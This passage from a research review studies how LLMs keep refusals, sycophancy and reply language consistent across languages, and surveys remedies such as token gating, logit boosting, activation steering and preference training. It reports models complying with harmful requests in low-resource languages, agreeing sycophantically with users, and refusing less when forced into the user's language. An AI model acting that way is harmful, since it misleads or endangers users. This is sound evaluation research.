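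The evidence on model size is mixed. In the refusal experiments of Krasnodębska and colleagues, the larger Llama model nearly always kept to the user's language after English-only training, but it still gave harmful answers to a fifth of Slovenian requests. Size seems to have helped the model reply in the right language more than it helped it refuse. In the test of values, scores varied more between languages in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 than in their smaller counterparts, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 compared with 4.2 for both smaller models. We would expect the opposite if larger models were more uniform, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

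Two other comparisons bear on model size but are inconclusive. The larger models in the detoxification experiment improved less, but Li and colleagues updated less than 2% of the parameters in those models and all of them in the smaller ones. Shah and colleagues attribute the differences in sycophancy to training coverage rather than size. Sarvam-M, a model specialized in Indian languages, favored agreement 19.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 20.5% in high-resource ones, but 56.8% in the rarest group. This is good evidence that coverage matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size, since none of the models had more than 24 billion parameters.

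In low-resource languages, the evidence better fits the English-tied reading. Llama 3 8B's English answers showed that it recognized most harmful requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but it was much more likely to comply when it answered in those languages. If refusal were a single shared behavior with an English habit of wording, the model should have refused just as often in any language. However, the 500 training examples that mostly fixed this contained harmful requests only in English, so the recognition of harm does seem to be shared, and the model lacked only the link from recognizing harm to refusing in a language such as Swahili.

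Evidence from new behaviors mostly supports the shared-behavior reading. In experiments by Li and colleagues, English-only training made models much less toxic on average across 17 languages, though the effect was weaker in some than in others. *Personality Vector* (2025) trained models on English dialogues to express particular personality traits, then merged the resulting changes into a Korean model and a Chinese model. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction. The paper concludes that the merged changes encode the traits themselves rather than particular English words. But both models were built for the languages tested, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less training data.

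These results best fit a combination of the two readings. In languages a model knows well, it seems to apply much of what it learned in English, and sometimes only the wording stays English, as with gpt-oss-20b in German. In languages with little training data, the decision itself is often weaker. Qwen's sycophancy is an exception, because it differed greatly even between English and Spanish.

A better test would be to train several sizes of the same model on a new, harmless behavior, such as asking about a user's budget before recommending a product, using only English examples. Researchers could then count how often each model asks the question when users write in other languages, and which language it asks in. If the models asked users writing in Swahili as often as those writing in English, but asked them in English, the shared-behavior reading would be right. If they hardly ever asked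 users writing in Swahili but still gave them sensible recommendations, the behavior would be tied to English.

### Checking a model's character only in English

Developers may want to know whether a model keeps its character in other languages, meaning its usual way of refusing, disagreeing and giving advice. Testing in English can't show this, and the results can mislead in either direction. They would overstate how easily Qwen 2.5 7B gives in to Japanese users, greatly understate how often Llama 3.1 8B complies with harmful requests in Yoruba, and miss Claude Sonnet's Hindi refusals entirely.

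*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure of "language-exclusive sycophancy", which counts prompts where the model agrees with the user in one language but disagrees or stays neutral in all the others. An English test will miss these cases unless that one language is English.

Translating an English test literally may hide differences that real users would encounter. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found more sycophancy in Hindi than in English in all four models it tested, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In one model, it also tested literal translations of the English prompts. Sycophancy stayed close to the English level with these and rose only when the content was adapted to Indian culture. This last result is uncertain because it comes from a single model.

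Another shortcut is to tell the model that the user is a native speaker of some language instead of testing the model in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two methods for advice about personal relationships in 12 languages. When told that the user was a native speaker, models recommended confrontation more often and redirection less often than when they wrote in that language. This held for all 12 languages, so such descriptions can't replace tests in the language.

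In each language, testers should record separately whether the model recognizes the situation, what it decides and which language it answers in, because each failure needs a different remedy. If a model lacks a fact in Japanese, it needs better knowledge of Japanese, but a model that abandons correct answers needs training to stick to them. Developers who can't test every language could choose ones from different families, since Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Good results in Polish would then be some evidence that the model behaves well in Czech, but much weaker evidence that it does in Yoruba.

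## What reduces the switching, and at what cost

A developer can try to keep a model in the user's language by changing the prompt, restricting which tokens the model can choose, adjusting its hidden states or training it further. Whether each method works is also evidence about why the model switches. For example, if naming the language in the prompt is enough, the model could already write in that language.

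### Telling or showing the model which language to use

*OLA* tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on simple prompts that mix Korean and English. The models answered in the expected language 60.9% to 85.8% of the time, and nearly always when the prompt named the language. They could write both languages but often failed to infer which one the user wanted. Users specified the language of the answer in only about 13% of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English.

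Giving a model a general rule for choosing its reply language is less reliable than naming the language. The researchers added a standing instruction to answer in the language of the prompt's grammar, then tested English prompts containing Korean phrases. Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate rose from 21.7% to 96.5%, but Qwen 2.5's fell from 75.2% to 26.0%, and to 2.7% when four examples accompanied the instruction. Most of the failures were replies in Korean, the reverse of the usual problem. In the two model families that the researchers compared with their base versions, preference tuning had made Korean replies more common. Post-training can evidently push a model away from English too, so a remedy that does only that may replace unwanted English with unwanted replies in other languages.

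Worked examples helped Command R's base model much more consistently. The table shows Marchisio and colleagues' line-level pass rates, in percent, for prompts that only imply a language and for English prompts that name another language.

| What preceded the prompt | Base model, implied | Base model, named | Finished assistant, implied | Finished assistant, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.6 | 68.1 |
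| Question-and-answer layout only | 85.3 | 20.9 | – | – |
| One example | 94.1 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
| Five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 | – | – |

A single example, in a language other than the one tested, produced most of the base model's gain. This suggests that the model already had the skill and only needed to be shown what the task was.

A single example lowered the finished assistant's score by 30 points when the prompt only implied which language to use. The researchers presented the example as an earlier turn of the conversation, and the assistant may have kept using that turn's language, as Claude Opus 4.5 tends to do when a user changes language. A developer who puts English examples in a product's standing instructions could therefore cause the switching.

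### Restricting the choice of tokens

Safer sampling settings hardly prevent switching. In *Language Confusion Gate*, always picking the most likely token lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Marchisio and colleagues tried beam search, which develops several versions of a reply at once and keeps the most probable. Going from one version to ten raised Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0%, but on English prompts that asked for a reply in another language, the line-level pass rate fell from 74.1% to 68.4%. Searching for more probable replies produced more in the wrong language, which is hard to explain if switches are accidents of sampling.

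The Language Confusion Gate intervenes more selectively and leaves the model itself unchanged. It is a small network that uses the model's last hidden state before each token to predict which groups of tokens are acceptable next. The groups are Chinese and Japanese characters, the Latin alphabet, symbols, and all other scripts. If sampling could produce a Latin or Chinese token that the gate rejects, the gate removes that token's group from the candidates.

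The gate learns from the model's own most likely tokens. The researchers trained one version of the gate on the original scores and another on scores divided by the length of each token's row in the unembedding matrix, to remove the advantage of long rows. The table shows the percentage of translations with stray Latin letters.

| Model | No gate | Gate trained on original scores | Gate trained on adjusted scores |
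|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The gate can only remove candidates, so its success shows that the model already had usable words in the right language among them. The ranking of tokens at confusion points had suggested the same. The adjusted version did better in all four models, which supports the idea that row length contributes to stray words.

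The gate had little effect on accuracy. Scores on exam questions in five languages changed by less than one point. In programming tasks, the two Qwen models' first-attempt success rates fell by about one percentage point, and gpt-oss-20b's rose slightly. The larger drawback was that the gate blocked some legitimate foreign words. On a set of sentences where 38.4% of the reference translations keep Latin letters, Qwen3-8B used such letters in 46.3% of its translations without the gate and 25.9% with it. The gate allowed 86.7% of a collection of English words that human judges considered natural in context.

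*Language-Aware Token Boosting* takes a gentler approach, adding a constant α to the score of every token in the target language's script. This multiplies the odds of those tokens against all others by e^α, but leaves the odds between any two boosted tokens unchanged. If a Korean word has a 10% probability and an English word 90%, an α of 3 raises the Korean word to 69%. An adaptive version adds the boost only when the best candidates inside and outside the target script have similar probabilities.

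With the target language's tokens boosted, Llama 3 8B wrote 0.1% of its Russian summaries, none of its Thai ones and 10.4% of its Korean ones in the wrong language. When the prompt named the language but no tokens were boosted, the rates were 2.9%, 2.3% and 27.3%. The French result suggests that the prompts in the boosted runs named the language too. French and English share an alphabet, so boosting French tokens also boosts nearly every English word, yet only 0.2% of French summaries were in the wrong language, the same as with naming alone. If the prompts did name the language, boosting helps when added to an explicit request, but the figures don't show that it works without one.

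The summaries didn't get worse. On a scale of 0 to 100, their word overlap with reference summaries rose from 14.7 to 16.4 in Korean and stayed about the same in Hindi. Simple boosting didn't slow the model down, but the adaptive version produced 27% fewer tokens per second.

### Steering the hidden states

Other researchers change the hidden state before the model calculates any scores. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used pairs of sentences with the same meaning to find a direction d in each layer that separates two languages, and the average distance Δ between the languages along it. During generation, the hidden state h becomes

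h′ = h + α × Δ × d,

where α sets the strength. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, an α of 5 turned the model's normally English output into text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. A random push of the same size produced 2.7%, so it was the direction that changed the language.

In the language pairs that included English, steering toward English worked more reliably than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5 2B, it also worked across more layers and strengths. Between Chinese and Spanish, there was no consistent difference between the two directions. This pattern fits the idea that models default to English internally. It also means that steering is less reliable in the direction a German or Korean user needs. Strong steering in the late layers also often made the text repetitive.

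In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) steered two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, only toward English. When Llama 3.2 1B continued texts that changed from English to Russian halfway, steering cut an index of language mixing in its output from 0.59 to 0.02, the same level as after purely English text. Small changes in steering strength could turn fluent output into repetition, and the best strength differed between language pairs.

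### Training at the point of error

*TLPO* describes a training method that changes as little as possible. When a model's reply contains a wrong-language token, the method goes to the first one and takes the 16 tokens that the model ranked highest there. It generates three more tokens after each candidate, because one character can span several tokens, and gives a reward R that depends on whether the result contains a language error. The training signal for each candidate is

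A = p × (R − μ) / Z,

where p is the candidate's probability, μ is the probability-weighted average reward, and Z makes the absolute values add up to 1. Suppose an English token has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0, and two Korean tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a reward of 1. The signals are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. Training pushes the English token down and the Korean tokens up in a ratio of three to one, matching the model's existing preference between them.

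The researchers compared this method with instruction tuning, DPO and ORPO, a preference method that also trains directly on the preferred answer. They counted the replies that had no wrong-language words, once ignoring English words and once treating them as errors. The table gives average percentages for four small models trained in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

| Training | Clean replies, English ignored | Accuracy | Clean replies, English an error | Accuracy |
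|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Instruction tuning | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

Removing English lowered accuracy by two points even with the most careful method. The researchers attribute the loss to suppressing a language that the models rely on for knowledge and reasoning. Instruction tuning did badly on the strict count, although a small share of multilingual data had almost eliminated whole lines of English in Command R. One reason is that a reply fails the strict count if it contains even one English term. The tuned models' accuracy is also identical in both settings, so the researchers probably scored the same models twice, without training them to avoid English.

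TLPO also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens outside the 16 it trained on. That would make sense if tokens of one language share internal controls, such as the neurons Nie and colleagues switched off in Llama 3 8B. The TLPO researchers also tried GRPO with a reward for whole replies free of errors, but the replies kept getting shorter, so they left those results out.

Preference tuning can also target the language choice directly, which ordinary refusal pairs do not. *OLA* pairs an answer in the expected language with one in the wrong language. Training OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 such pairs raised its pass rate on English prompts with Korean phrases by 8 or 9 points (the paper's figures differ). With Chinese phrases instead, the rate rose from 32.5% to about 48%, although the training contained no Chinese. We would expect this if the model had partly learned a rule about matching the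 user's language. But the pass rate fell from 47.9% to 43.8% when the instruction was in English and the text to work on was in Korean.

### Would these remedies work on refusals?

The experiments above used translation, summarization, exam questions, code and general instructions. None of these remedies appears to have been tested on the language of refusals, hedges or corrections. The token-level remedies would probably miss many English refusals.

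The gate and the boosting method distinguish scripts rather than languages. "I'm sorry" and "Es tut mir leid" both use the Latin alphabet, so the gate would let gpt-oss-20b refuse a German request in English. The gate would have a better chance of preventing an English refusal to a Korean request, but it doesn't intervene when none of the model's most likely candidates belong to the groups the gate predicted. Adaptive boosting likewise does nothing when one language is much more likely than the others, and a model that has learned a fixed English refusal may be that confident in English. The gate also always allows the script of the previous word, so an English sentence can continue once it has begun.

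Preference pairs that differ in language look more promising. A developer could match a German refusal with an English refusal of the same German request and mark the English one as worse. If a few hundred pairs in some languages fixed refusals in others, the model would already have been able to refuse in languages other than English and would have lacked only a rule about which language to use.

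#### Language consistency against safety

A remedy that puts replies in the right language could also make them harmful. Suppose a model answers a harmful Korean request with an English refusal 90% of the time, a Korean refusal 2% of the time and a Korean reply that complies 8% of the time. It refuses 92% of the time in total. If a filter removes the English option, the model refuses only 20% of the time and complies 80% of the time. Boosting the Korean options moves the model toward the same result, because it preserves the odds between them.

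Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that explicitly enforcing the user's language can make small models such as Llama 8B less safe. They didn't test enforcement separately, but their training runs show a related pattern. The table breaks down the 8B model's replies to harmful Slovak requests, in percent, after training on refusals in one language at a time.

| Language of the training refusals | Replies in Slovak | Harmful replies |
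|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Latvian | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| English | 23.4 | 3.6 |
| Slovak | 48.1 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 23.7 |
| Italian | 78.6 | 25.3 |

The two versions that kept to Slovak most often were also the most harmful. Across the twelve training languages, the correlation between keeping to Slovak and harmfulness is about 0.66, with Latvian as the clearest exception. This doesn't prove that using Slovak caused the harm, because if the model complies in Slovak and refuses in another language, any training that makes it refuse less often will also leave more replies in Slovak.

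The better evidence for a conflict is the earlier finding that Llama 3 8B complied with far more harmful requests in low-resource languages when it had to answer in those languages rather than in English. Training can avoid the conflict, at least in larger models. After training on refusals in six high-resource languages, the 70B Llama almost always answered in the user's language and rarely gave a harmful answer. A developer who wants to filter out English should therefore first check that the model reliably refuses harmful requests in the user's language.

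### Working through English and translating back

A small model may write a low-resource language so badly that keeping it in that language doesn't help users. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a translation model to translate ordinary tasks, such as writing a polite request, into English for Llama and then translate its answers back. In low-resource languages, a judge model rated the 8B models' translated answers as more fluent and correct than direct answers, even those from Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B models gained little, and the 8B models' scores fell slightly in high-resource languages.

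The small models evidently lacked skill in these languages, since they could do the tasks better in English. Training them only to match the user's language would not fix that. Translation would also return a refusal in the user's language. But the researchers tested the method on harmless tasks, and a harmful request can lose its harmful meaning in translation, so the method's effect on safety is uncertain.

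### When English is the right reply

Some users expect English even when they write their instructions in another language. *OLA* distinguishes requests to understand a text from requests to change it. A Korean speaker who asks for an explanation of an English passage expects Korean, while one who asks for a revision of an English draft expects English. A filter that always enforced the language of the instruction would keep the second user from getting a revision in English.

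Users are likely to mind a reply in the wrong language. Six native speakers of Korean or English judged how serious such a reply would be for each simple prompt in *OLA*. They rated more than 92% of the cases as uncomfortable, meaning they would specify the language in future, or critical, meaning they would reject the reply and ask again. The requests were ordinary, and all six raters had at least a basic knowledge of the other language. Someone who reads no English would presumably be worse off. But an unreadable one-line refusal is less of a problem for a user than an unreadable essay.

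Answering in English may be safer when a model writes the user's language poorly. Suppose a Latvian speaker asks Llama 3.1 8B whether two medicines are safe together. The judge model rated Llama's Latvian 1.7 out of 5 for fluency on average, and its English 4.2. A garbled Latvian sentence could lose the word "not" and tell the user that a dangerous combination is safe. A clear English warning avoids that risk, and the user can put it into a translation program.

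This argument assumes that the user can recognize the English text as a warning and translate it. Users who can't do both would be left without any warning, and the language matters most to them. The argument also depends on the model writing the user's language badly, so it gives no reason to refuse a German speaker in English if the model writes good German.

A warning could appear in both English and the user's language, with the English version as a safeguard against errors in the other. Anthropic's constitution suggests replying in both languages when an operator's request for English is ambiguous. Short refusals are easier to handle than warnings if a model uses the same sentence every time, as gpt-oss-20b nearly does, because people can translate that sentence once for each language. Corrections and hedges depend on what the user asked, so the model has to be able to write them in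 the user's language itself.
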